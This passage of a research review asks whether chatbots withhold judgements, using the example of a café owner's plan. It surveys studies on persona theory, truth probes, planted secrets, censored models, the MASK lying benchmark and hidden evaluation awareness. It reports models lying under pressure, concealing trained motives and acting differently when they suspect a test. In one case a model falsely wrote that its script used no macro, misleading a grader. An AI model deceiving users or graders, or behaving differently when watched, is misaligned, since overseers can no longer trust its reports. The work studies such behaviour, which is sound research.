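*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experts about which research ideas are better. Ten AI safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in both ratings. Other researchers' ratings agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

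The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, performed near chance.

A model could have a stable verdict that differs from the experts', so low agreement with them does not show that it has no verdict. Swapping the order of the two proposals tests stability more directly. Baig and colleagues found that this changed the probability a model gave to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points.

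Suppose a model gives the café plan a 60% chance of being the better of two plans when it appears first and 40% when it appears second. The average is 50%, so the apparent preference was only for the first position. If the figures were 80% and 60%, the average would be 70%, and a preference for the café plan would remain. Even after the researchers averaged over both orders, the models that were more sensitive to order agreed less with the experts.

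The order of presentation also affects how models judge images. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* asked models to pick the best and worst images from small sets of artworks, photographs and illustrations, and showed each set in three different orders. The strongest system got both right in all three orders for 26.5% of the sets, compared with 68.9% for human experts.

Like chatbot B, the models seem to have made some of their errors on the research proposals by answering a different question. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a prompt about a research problem. The rubric told the judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but models often focused on this anyway when both proposals came from the same prompt. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy on the 18 such pairs by 17 percentage points.

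Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals came from different prompts. Its overall figure of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals came from the same prompt. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but guessing would give about half on average. Fable may have consistently preferred proposals that answered the prompt closely, a preference the experts did not share.

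Fable agreed with the experts about as often when it rated each proposal separately from 1 to 5 (58% of pairs) as when it compared proposals. Its choices in the two formats could still differ on many pairs. If one set of choices matches the experts on 60% of pairs and another matches them on 58%, the two sets could agree with each other on anywhere from 18% to 98% of pairs.

The amount of reasoning mattered more. In direct comparisons, Fable agreed with the experts 48% of the time at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. If a verdict improves with reasoning, part of it probably forms during the reasoning. The chatbot might therefore have praised the café owner's plan in its first reply because it had not yet worked out what was wrong with the plan.

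The experts did not start with stable shared verdicts either. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident ratings were counted, and requiring a larger gap between ratings helped raise it further. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable reasoned briefly and had no web search. Both may have lacked the time or information to form a considered opinion.

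*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement by its results instead of by agreement with experts. In each of eight tasks, a model designed experiments on an open-ended AI research problem, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt at each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

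A model that rated every idea alike, as chatbot C does, would be unlikely to perform this well. Opus 5.5 must distinguish between experiments in some way that guides its choices, which is closer to a judgement than praise or criticism given on request. But it saw each experiment's result before designing the next, so it could abandon a bad idea without having recognised it as bad beforehand. The café owner needs a verdict before signing the lease, so would have to rely on the kind of judgement that *TASTE* measures.

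## The view that answers are learned patterns spoken in character

One influential view is that no single speaker is behind all of a chatbot's replies. If the helpful assistant is only one of many characters a model learns to play, a chatbot that praises the café plan and then condemns it may be giving replies that suit two different characters rather than contradicting itself.

### From simulators to personas

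The pseudonymous writer janus (2022), in *Simulators*, compared a text predictor such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rolling rock and a person with a goal, but only the person has the goal. Similarly, the model governs how a text continues, while any goals and beliefs belong to the characters in the text. janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. The same simulator can continue a story as the villain or as the villain's opponent. janus saw no evidence of an agent behind the characters, and so rejected the idea that the model is an actor who wants to play them well.

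If this view is right, asking a model a question may not get the correct answer even when the model can produce it, because a wrong answer can be the most likely continuation. Astral Codex Ten retells a story from janus's essay about a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a smart one. The model need not have been holding the smart answer back, because the first prompt may just have made a different kind of text more likely. A request for brutal honesty could likewise change the kind of text the model produces without necessarily improving the answer.

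Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense, so it can neither be honestly mistaken nor set out to deceive, but it can play a character who is mistaken or deceitful. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. If it names France as the champions, it is playing a helpful person with the knowledge of 2018. Shanahan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to users who think they have exposed a chatbot's true nature by provoking it into making threats. They argue that these users have only brought out another character, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". The café owner's brutal critic would presumably be another.

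Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser than an actor who knows the part in advance. It has a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows that range, much as each answer narrowed the possible secrets in the guessing games. When the café owner asks for an opinion, the reply could come from an encouraging friend, a bank manager or a bored stranger on a forum. Once the reply opens with "Excellent", the friend becomes much more likely than the bank manager.

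Both accounts concern models that have had only pre-training, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well theirs applies after post-training. Marks and colleagues apply the idea to the chatbots people use, citing evidence that these chatbots reuse what they learned about characters in pre-training. For example, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. Marks and colleagues report that sycophancy has such a pattern, and that training, prompts and examples in a conversation can strengthen or weaken it.

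The three accounts differ most over belief. janus accepts that a model stores a vast amount of knowledge, but attributes beliefs to the characters the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues allow only that a model can play a character who believes things. Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs to the Assistant, so in their account it could think a plan is weak but praise it out of kindness. The café owner's suspicion might then be correct about the character.

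### What could be behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything in the model besides the Assistant has goals. They describe several possibilities, which would explain praise for a weak café plan in different ways:

| View | What there is besides the Assistant | How the praise could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth, named after an alien monster | An agent with inscrutable goals that plays the Assistant | The agent rates the plan as weak but has the Assistant praise it |
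| Actor | Another humanlike character who plays the Assistant | The actor has doubts but gives the Assistant kinder lines |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks | It chooses an encouraging character, who means the praise |
| Operating system | Nothing with goals of its own | The Assistant likes the plan or hides its doubts |

The idea that models withhold judgements is hardest to apply to a router, which switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar who knows what happened, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the model as a whole has misled the user, but no character has lied. A chatbot might similarly review a stranger's plan as an accountant and a user's own plan as a kind friend who doesn't consider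 the rent. The friend's review would be sincere, and the accountant would have no judgement of the user's plan to withhold.

Some evidence counts against both extremes in the table. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude text outside the chat format, it mostly continued it as a pre-trained model would, with no sign of an agent pursuing its own goals. But the Assistant's preferences did sometimes affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. In one test, a user's message described a coin flip and broke off just before the result. Heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant a harmful one that it dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of this test, the pre-trained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed more than what the Assistant character says, though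 the character's traits may simply have carried over into other text.

A model can also contradict its earlier verdict without any motive. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model had learned two things about the Assistant that conflict here: that it is knowledgeable, and that it tends to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

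### The mentor and the critic

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) studied roles very close to an encouraging mentor and a harsh critic. They had two small Llama models play ten characters, each answering the same questions. Five characters were sycophantic, including a flatterer and a cheerleader, and five were not, including a critic and a tough-love mentor. For each character, they averaged the model's hidden states over the character's replies. These averages varied most along a direction that clearly separated the sycophantic characters from the others.

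The critic and the flatterer therefore correspond to different internal states, as we would expect if both are learned roles. But this direction shows only what kind of character is speaking. The model might have rated a plan equally low in both roles, or it might not have rated the plan at all.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish kinds of false answer without deciding whether the model itself has beliefs. Researchers regenerate a reply many times. If the model is making things up, the replies will vary widely in meaning. If it is playing an honest character with wrong information, they will mostly agree. A deceptive character's replies may also agree within one conversation, but they should change with what the listener knows. In their example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer talks to one buyer who knows only the car's mileage and another who knows only its age.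 The dealer has to mislead each buyer about a different fact, so comparing the two conversations exposes the deception.

In the café case, the test would use a plan with two weaknesses, a high rent and an empty street. One owner would mention the rent and another would mention the street. A deceptive character would admit the weakness the owner already knew about and hide the other, while an encouraging mentor would probably play down both. The test resembles Shkolnikov's experiment with the trading agent, in which concealment depended on whether the manager already knew about the tip.

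### Llama as Darwin

If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better or may be wrong too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated whether a role-playing model is more like the author who knows better or the one who is wrong. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten real people from the past, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five historical types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

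The researchers created the characters in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the person. Light fine-tuning added training on 300 questions answered in character. Character training, which was more thorough, taught the model to prefer replies that fitted a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a version of Llama on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

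To measure what the model represented as true, they trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's simple factual statements. Raw probe scores are hard to compare between differently trained models, so they put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

The calibrated score is 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one, so a rise of 0.05 is a twentieth of the distance between them. For example, if false statements have an average raw score of −2 and true ones average 3, a raw score of −1.75 becomes 0.25 / 5, or 0.05.

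The researchers also tested how firmly the model held to a false claim. They put the claim in the model's own earlier reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results were:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Claims defended | Answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
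| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After light fine-tuning to impersonate characters, Llama answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation, and a judge accepted 98% of the answers as in character. But the characters' false beliefs scored only 0.43 after the fine-tuning, up from an implied starting score of about 0.38, while truths that the characters would have accepted scored 0.86. Prompting also changed what the model said but mostly preserved its representation of the facts.

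Llama's tendency to back down when challenged does not fully explain the low rate of defended claims, because the lightly trained model defended 65% of the true statements that its character would have accepted. It also often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character, such as Darwin.

The rises in the table are not strictly comparable. The figure for character training compares beliefs the character held with falsehoods it would have rejected, and it comes from an earlier layer than the figure for bad medical advice. At the later layer, the character training figure was 0.20, while the equivalent figure for light fine-tuning was about zero. The researchers got 0.20 with a probe they retrained on each new model, but the original probe gave only 0.04. Further checks suggested that most of this difference came from the calibration.

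The figure for bad medical advice comes from different statements, which deny atrocities or praise the people responsible. The rise was only 0.01 on plain facts, so the training did not confuse Llama about everything. But the 56% of claims it defended covers 13 kinds of statement. Llama defended false claims at high rates even about plain facts, so some of its firmness was a general tendency to defend claims. The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference from role-play. When the researchers trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, matching the amount of medical advice, it defended only 3% of her false beliefs.

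### What the truth probe may be tracking

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The starting score of 0.38 makes this worry more serious, because outdated theories sound more plausible than most falsehoods and old books state them as facts. Role-play had also caused errors in several truth probes in von Klinski and colleagues' tests.

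If the probe tracked what was likely in the current conversation, its scores should have changed when a prompt told Llama to speak as Darwin, and to some extent they did. At one layer, the prompt lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, but scores fell by only 0.91 for the character's false beliefs, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The character's false beliefs still scored outside the range of true statements, so the probe cannot simply have been tracking what Darwin would say. It could still have been tracking what modern texts usually say, which for most facts is the same as the truth.

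The challenge tests give some independent support because they don't use the probe. After light fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of the characters' beliefs whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation within each character was weak, averaging 0.21, but it appeared for 14 of the 15 characters. The relationship also held for how far training had moved each statement's score, so it wasn't only because some claims were more plausible to begin with. Nobody edited the representation to see whether the defence changed, so we don't know whether one caused the other.

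### Patterns that include a judgement

These results count against the view that a model contains only roles. Llama could speak as someone who believed in the aether while its hidden states still mostly represented the aether as false. But the results do not refute the view that models learn patterns from text. Tracking both the truth and people's beliefs helps a model predict text, especially when a character is lying, so learning to predict text can teach a model to represent facts separately from the speaker's opinions.

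Everything a model does depends on patterns it learned in training, including any assessment it makes of a plan. Saying "It is only a learned pattern" therefore doesn't answer the café owner, who wants to know whether one of those patterns amounts to a judgement of this plan, and whether it was active while the model praised the plan.

The experiment with historical characters is an imperfect guide to that question. The fact that the aether does not exist appears in thousands of texts, so Llama could have stored it before playing Darwin. A model would have to work out from the plan that this particular café will fail, and it might do so only when playing a character who would check the figures. Llama had also been told openly to play a part, unlike a model trained to censor itself or a chatbot that adopts an encouraging tone without being asked.

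The Assistant is also a much more deeply trained character than a Darwin who exists only in a prompt. Training Llama to play historical figures changed its truth scores as well as its replies, and made it 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths. If post-training rewards encouragement for long enough, it might likewise change how a model assesses plans. The chatbot would then judge café plans poorly, with no harsher assessment hidden from the user. Nobody has tested this, and training on historical figures may not be a close match for training that rewards encouragement.

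### Separate directions for knowledge and role

If a model represents the facts separately from what its character would say, researchers should be able to find a different direction for each in its hidden states. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate falsehoods a character would have believed from those it would have rejected. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. However, the probe may partly have detected subject matter, since the obsolete theories the character would have believed differ from the invented claims it would have rejected in other ways too.

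In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) looked for separate directions in four models that sometimes lied about what they knew. The models had denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that they did. Many of these lies had exactly the same words as honest denials, such as "I do not know the answer," so a detector that reads only the reply cannot tell them apart.

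Mahadik and Skapars had built the first direction from role-play, by taking the mean difference between a model's hidden states for deceptive characters and for honest ones. At one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, this direction gave most of the lies about knowledge lower deception scores than the honest answers, with an AUC of 0.148. None of the original deceptive characters lied by claiming ignorance, so Al Zami and colleagues added some that did. A direction built only from the new characters flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether it was true or false, so it was detecting the wording.

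To find the second direction, for knowledge, the researchers used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question, then took the mean difference between the hidden states for the answerable and unanswerable questions. The wording of the replies could not contribute to this difference because it was the same for both sets.

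They then tested both kinds of direction on lies and honest denials with identical wording. On Llama and Qwen, the three main role directions separated the lies from the honest denials no better than random directions could. On Gemma they only reached the edge of the random range, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it. The knowledge direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

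This is modest evidence that some models keep track of what information they have even when their answers deny having it. But the answerable and unanswerable questions still differed enough that a classifier that read only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with better-matched questions, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 86%, and the new direction met all 11 criteria they had fixed in advance. The direction could still partly reflect the type of question, and it would not make a reliable lie detector. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, each of the six detectors they tested this way, including one that combined knowledge with role, caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

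Researchers could adapt this design to the café. They would give a chatbot strong and weak plans of similar length and polish, add the same neutral sentence after each, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. Before showing it new plans, they would tell the chatbot to respond as an encouraging mentor or a harsh critic. If the direction separated strong plans from weak ones equally well in both roles, the chatbot would have information about a plan's quality even while praising it as a mentor, and researchers could test whether it used that information. If the direction separated them only in the critic role, the chatbot probably assessed plans only when its role called for it.

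## Cases in which models do withhold what they know

Researchers can be most certain that a model is withholding something when they gave it the secret themselves, because they know exactly what it leaves out. Nobody has that knowledge when a chatbot praises a user's café plan. Models also withhold things that researchers did not plant, but it is harder to show what the model knew while answering. A judgement counts as withheld only if it existed before anyone asked for it, the model could have stated it, and something else overrode it.

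### Secrets that researchers planted

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman. The training data included 500 user questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with replies that suited a woman but never said that the user was one. Other examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. A matching version treated every user as a man.

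The researchers then checked that the model used the fact. They asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender and the wording gave no clue. (An invented example is which changing room to use at a swimming pool.) The original Gemma did little better than guess. The trained model did about as well without being told the user's gender as the original did when the prompt stated it. Yet when a user asked in confidence what their gender was, the trained model replied that it had no information.

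The model could also put the secret into words. A smaller model acted as an auditor and tried to guess whether the user was male or female. Denials gave the auditor no information. The most effective methods had the secretive model continue a text instead of simply answering a question, and with these the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. This case therefore meets all the conditions. The model relies on the fact and can state it, but withholds it because it was trained to deny it.

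Reading the model's hidden states also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret appears in the hidden states behind only some of the denials. In the others, the model seems to follow a rule about what to say, as a receptionist might say "I can't discuss patients" without thinking of a particular patient. Similarly, a chatbot that could recognise a weak café plan might praise it without retrieving that judgement.

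Planted secrets can also make detection look too easy. Another of the models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold". In an earlier draft of the paper, methods that read its hidden states did unrealistically well, because the narrow training had biased them towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. After that, none of their methods helped the auditor much when it had only the model's replies to direct questions about the word.

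A model can conceal a motive as well as a fact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score replies during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

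To read the model's hidden states, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of it to describe a hidden state in words and a second copy to rebuild the state from that description alone. The first copy received a higher reward when the second rebuilt the state more accurately. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, the descriptions often referred to known biases of reward models. An automated auditor with access to these descriptions could identify the hidden motive without seeing any of the training data. However, the copy that wrote the descriptions had started with the same knowledge of the Oxford study as the model, so some descriptions may have come from that knowledge and not from the hidden state.

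### Censored models

Political censorship provides a more natural test because nobody created it as an experiment. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Chinese models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When users ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly.

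The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, within limits on the number per topic, then tuned their methods on 10 and tested them on the other 90. Discarding the questions that Qwen usually answered well raises the rate of false answers. The researchers also preferred questions that produced both true and false answers to questions that the model always refused, which affects the mixture of the two. The results therefore can't show how often Qwen makes false statements about these topics in general.

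To grade the answers, Casademunt and colleagues compiled more than 1,500 facts from the replies of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check them. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

The smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts in ten ordinary answers to each question, combined. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73%. The training data contained none of the facts, so the model must already have known them. Methods that needed no training also produced large improvements in three much bigger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the falsehoods.

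A model that has only partly learned a fact will also state it correctly sometimes, so a mixture of true and false answers doesn't prove suppression. But general honesty training would be unlikely to recover so many facts if the model had only partly learned them. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, though by less. Part of the improvement may therefore come from disrupting the censorship, which would still mean that the model had been withholding facts.

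Casademunt and colleagues also showed the censored models their own answers, presented as the work of another model, and asked whether they were accurate. The models identified the false answers nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. The researchers left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false. When they instead asked the models whether their last reply had been inaccurate or biased, the larger model still did well, though it raised more false alarms. The smaller model said its reply was inaccurate more often after true answers than after false ones.

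A model that recognises a falsehood when asked about it later may not have recognised it while writing it. Probes give some evidence about whether it did. The researchers trained them on identical statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, then applied them to the censored answers. Compared with asking the model later, the probes were almost as good at detecting false answers from the smaller model, but worse for the larger one. This evidence is limited because the researchers chose the wording of the instructions partly by how well the resulting probes worked on similar answers, and because the probes might have responded to the style of official statements.

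Even so, this is the strongest natural evidence of withholding, because the models have the facts and can state them, but a specific part of their training discourages them from doing so. It remains uncertain how often the facts are active while a model writes a false answer.

### Saying one thing under pressure and another when asked neutrally

Models can also contradict themselves without being trained to hide a subject. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Its 1,500 scenarios give a model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.

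Ren and colleagues designed scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but they did not measure intent. Separately, they asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and they added two related questions for facts with a yes-or-no answer. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief, so a changed answer could not count as a lie.

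In the 2025 results, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but were, if anything, less honest. Computing power had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so ignorance cannot be the main explanation for the false statements.

Newer models do much better. Scores on Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *MASK*, range from about 42% to 96% on 500 private scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's test results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

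These scores are the share of scenarios in which a model did not lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief count in its favour. A model that lies in 4% of scenarios, evades or has no clear belief in 30%, and tells the truth in 66% would score 96%. According to Scale Labs, evasions and cases with no clear belief make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. The scenario writers also tried to get particular older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to lie, so the lie rates don't show how often models lie in everyday conversations.

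Progress has not been steady either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's standing instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the claim fairly harmless.

In many MASK scenarios, the model's belief is well established, the model states it freely when asked neutrally, and the prompt contains the pressure to say otherwise. But the user is not always the one misled. In about half of the scenarios on disinformation, the user asks for the falsehood outright and so knows it is false. The café owner's suspicion better matches the 27% of scenarios in which private instructions give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. These scenarios don't need a test of belief, because the facts are in the prompt.

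MASK could not settle the café case, because Ren and colleagues excluded subjective and widely disputed questions. They also counted only explicit falsehoods as lies. According to the announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, lies of omission count as evasion, so a chatbot that praised the café's menu but left out the rent would not lose points for honesty.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

In the cases so far, the model learned the relevant fact in training or read it in the prompt. It would have to work out a verdict on a café plan for itself. It also has to work out for itself that a conversation might be a test, and models often seem to suspect this without mentioning it.

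*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two versions of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, the newer Opus 4.6 identified more of the tests than Opus 4.5 did (45.5% against 12.5%), but it spontaneously mentioned being tested less often (2.3% of cases against 11.0%). The question itself could have prompted the recognition, though.

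Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the model suspected a test while it was still replying. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But a description of its hidden states included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

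Such descriptions often contain false details, so a single example is weak evidence. The researchers therefore took 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

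The measure also changed as expected if it tracks the model's suspicion. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests tended to lower it, although some differences were small enough to be chance. Steering the hidden states towards the idea of a test raised it, and steering them away lowered it, on all six sets of tests the researchers tried. These checks support the view that the measure rises and falls with suspicion, but not that its exact level is accurate. In the blackmail test, for example, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than that suspicion appeared in the descriptions, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to cover a long reply.

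Evidence from simpler probes is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived a direction in models' activations from prompts that mention either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six open models studied, this direction separated test prompts from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign that the model suspected a test. But test prompts and users' messages differ in many ways that a probe could detect, so these results don't show that the models were hiding what they knew. Probe scores also hardly predicted which replies would mention a test, and for four of the six models the correlation was no stronger than for random directions.

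To find out which methods work, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark its reply with the symbol § whenever it judged that it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's hidden states, using ten probes and two families of methods that translate hidden states into words. None did consistently better than chance. They did not test the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used.

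The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 91% of replies to a multiple-choice exam, but it appeared in replies to a set of harmful requests only when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. The model may have been marking exam questions more than tests in general.

Reports on newer models suggest that they fairly often suspect they are being tested without saying so. The unofficial summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in 6.5% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns, hidden states pointed to such a suspicion but the output did not. The signs were unclear in a further 9.4%, and the model mentioned a test in only about 1%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 of 43% of whole conversations in Anthropic's behavioural tests, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. That figure includes suspicions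 the model stated, but it counts only those a reviewer could link to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when it was told that the task was part of a benchmark. Telling the previous version the same thing had little effect, reducing its rate of cheating from 57% to 53%. The models were told about the test and did not have to infer it, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

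Models probably have these suspicions before anyone asks about them, and they can state them. It is less clear that anything overrides the suspicions. Nobody in these conversations asked the model whether it was being tested, and people leave most of what they notice unsaid. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, says it is good to flag a suspected test. These suspicions are therefore better described as unspoken than withheld, unless researchers find something in training that discourages the model from mentioning them.

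### Misleading reports about the model's own work

The motive is clearer when a model reports on a task that someone will grade. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are stored sets of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. Descriptions of its hidden states mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. peralice likewise found that Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. In both cases, anyone can compare the claim with the code, so no probe is needed to show that it was false.

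Another example, from Claude Opus 4.6, shows how a model can omit information without planning to deceive. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately and said that the user could not see the tool's output.

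Opus gave the user the right number but did not say that the tool it had used was faulty. Tracing the computation showed that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool, and that its own answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. Descriptions of its hidden states, produced by a separate method, mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the point where it wrote 491. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the conflict between its answer and the tool's result without planning to hide it.

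### What is missing from the case of praise

In the strongest of these cases, something specific discourages the model from telling the truth, and researchers can establish what the model knows without relying on the disputed answer.

| Case | What discourages the model from saying it | How researchers know what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | Training to deny it | They planted the fact and checked that the model used it |
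| Censored history | Training to avoid the subject | The model gives the facts in other answers |
| False statements in MASK | Pressure in the prompt | Consistent neutral answers, or facts in the prompt |
| An unmentioned suspicion of a test | Nothing identified so far | Hidden states, which respond to more realistic prompts |
| A false report to a grader | The prospect of a better grade | The model's own code |
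| Praise for a weak café plan | A general reward for pleasing replies | Nothing comparable |

Preference training favours agreeable replies, so models have an incentive to give ordinary praise. But this reward for warmth applies to every plan, good or bad, and a model can earn it by raising all its ratings or by never learning to look for faults. Censorship training, by contrast, targets particular facts that the model has already learned.

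A company's instructions could give a model a more specific incentive to withhold its judgement. Suppose a bank instructs its chatbot to encourage applicants, and the chatbot praises an applicant's plan for a café but rates the plan as weak when the bank's staff ask. This would be much like a MASK scenario. The behaviour that Anthropic reports in Mythos 5.1 is relevant because a model might well judge that praising the café plan is harmless.

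Establishing what the model knows about the plan is harder. Researchers could ask the model about it several times in neutral terms, as in MASK, and, if the answers are consistent, compare them with what the model tells the owner. Models' ratings of research proposals depend so much on the prompt that many plans would probably fall into the "no belief" category.

Researchers could avoid that problem by teaching a model a rule that exists nowhere else, such as that cafés in an invented town fail if they face north. They would check that the model follows the rule when advising a bank, then train it on ordinary preferences for friendly replies, with no examples of denying or concealing anything. If the model still advised the bank against north-facing cafés but praised plans for them to their owners, it would be withholding a judgement that nobody had trained it to hide. If it began recommending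 these cafés to the bank as well, the training would have changed the judgement itself.

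## Whether a model can report its own internal judgements

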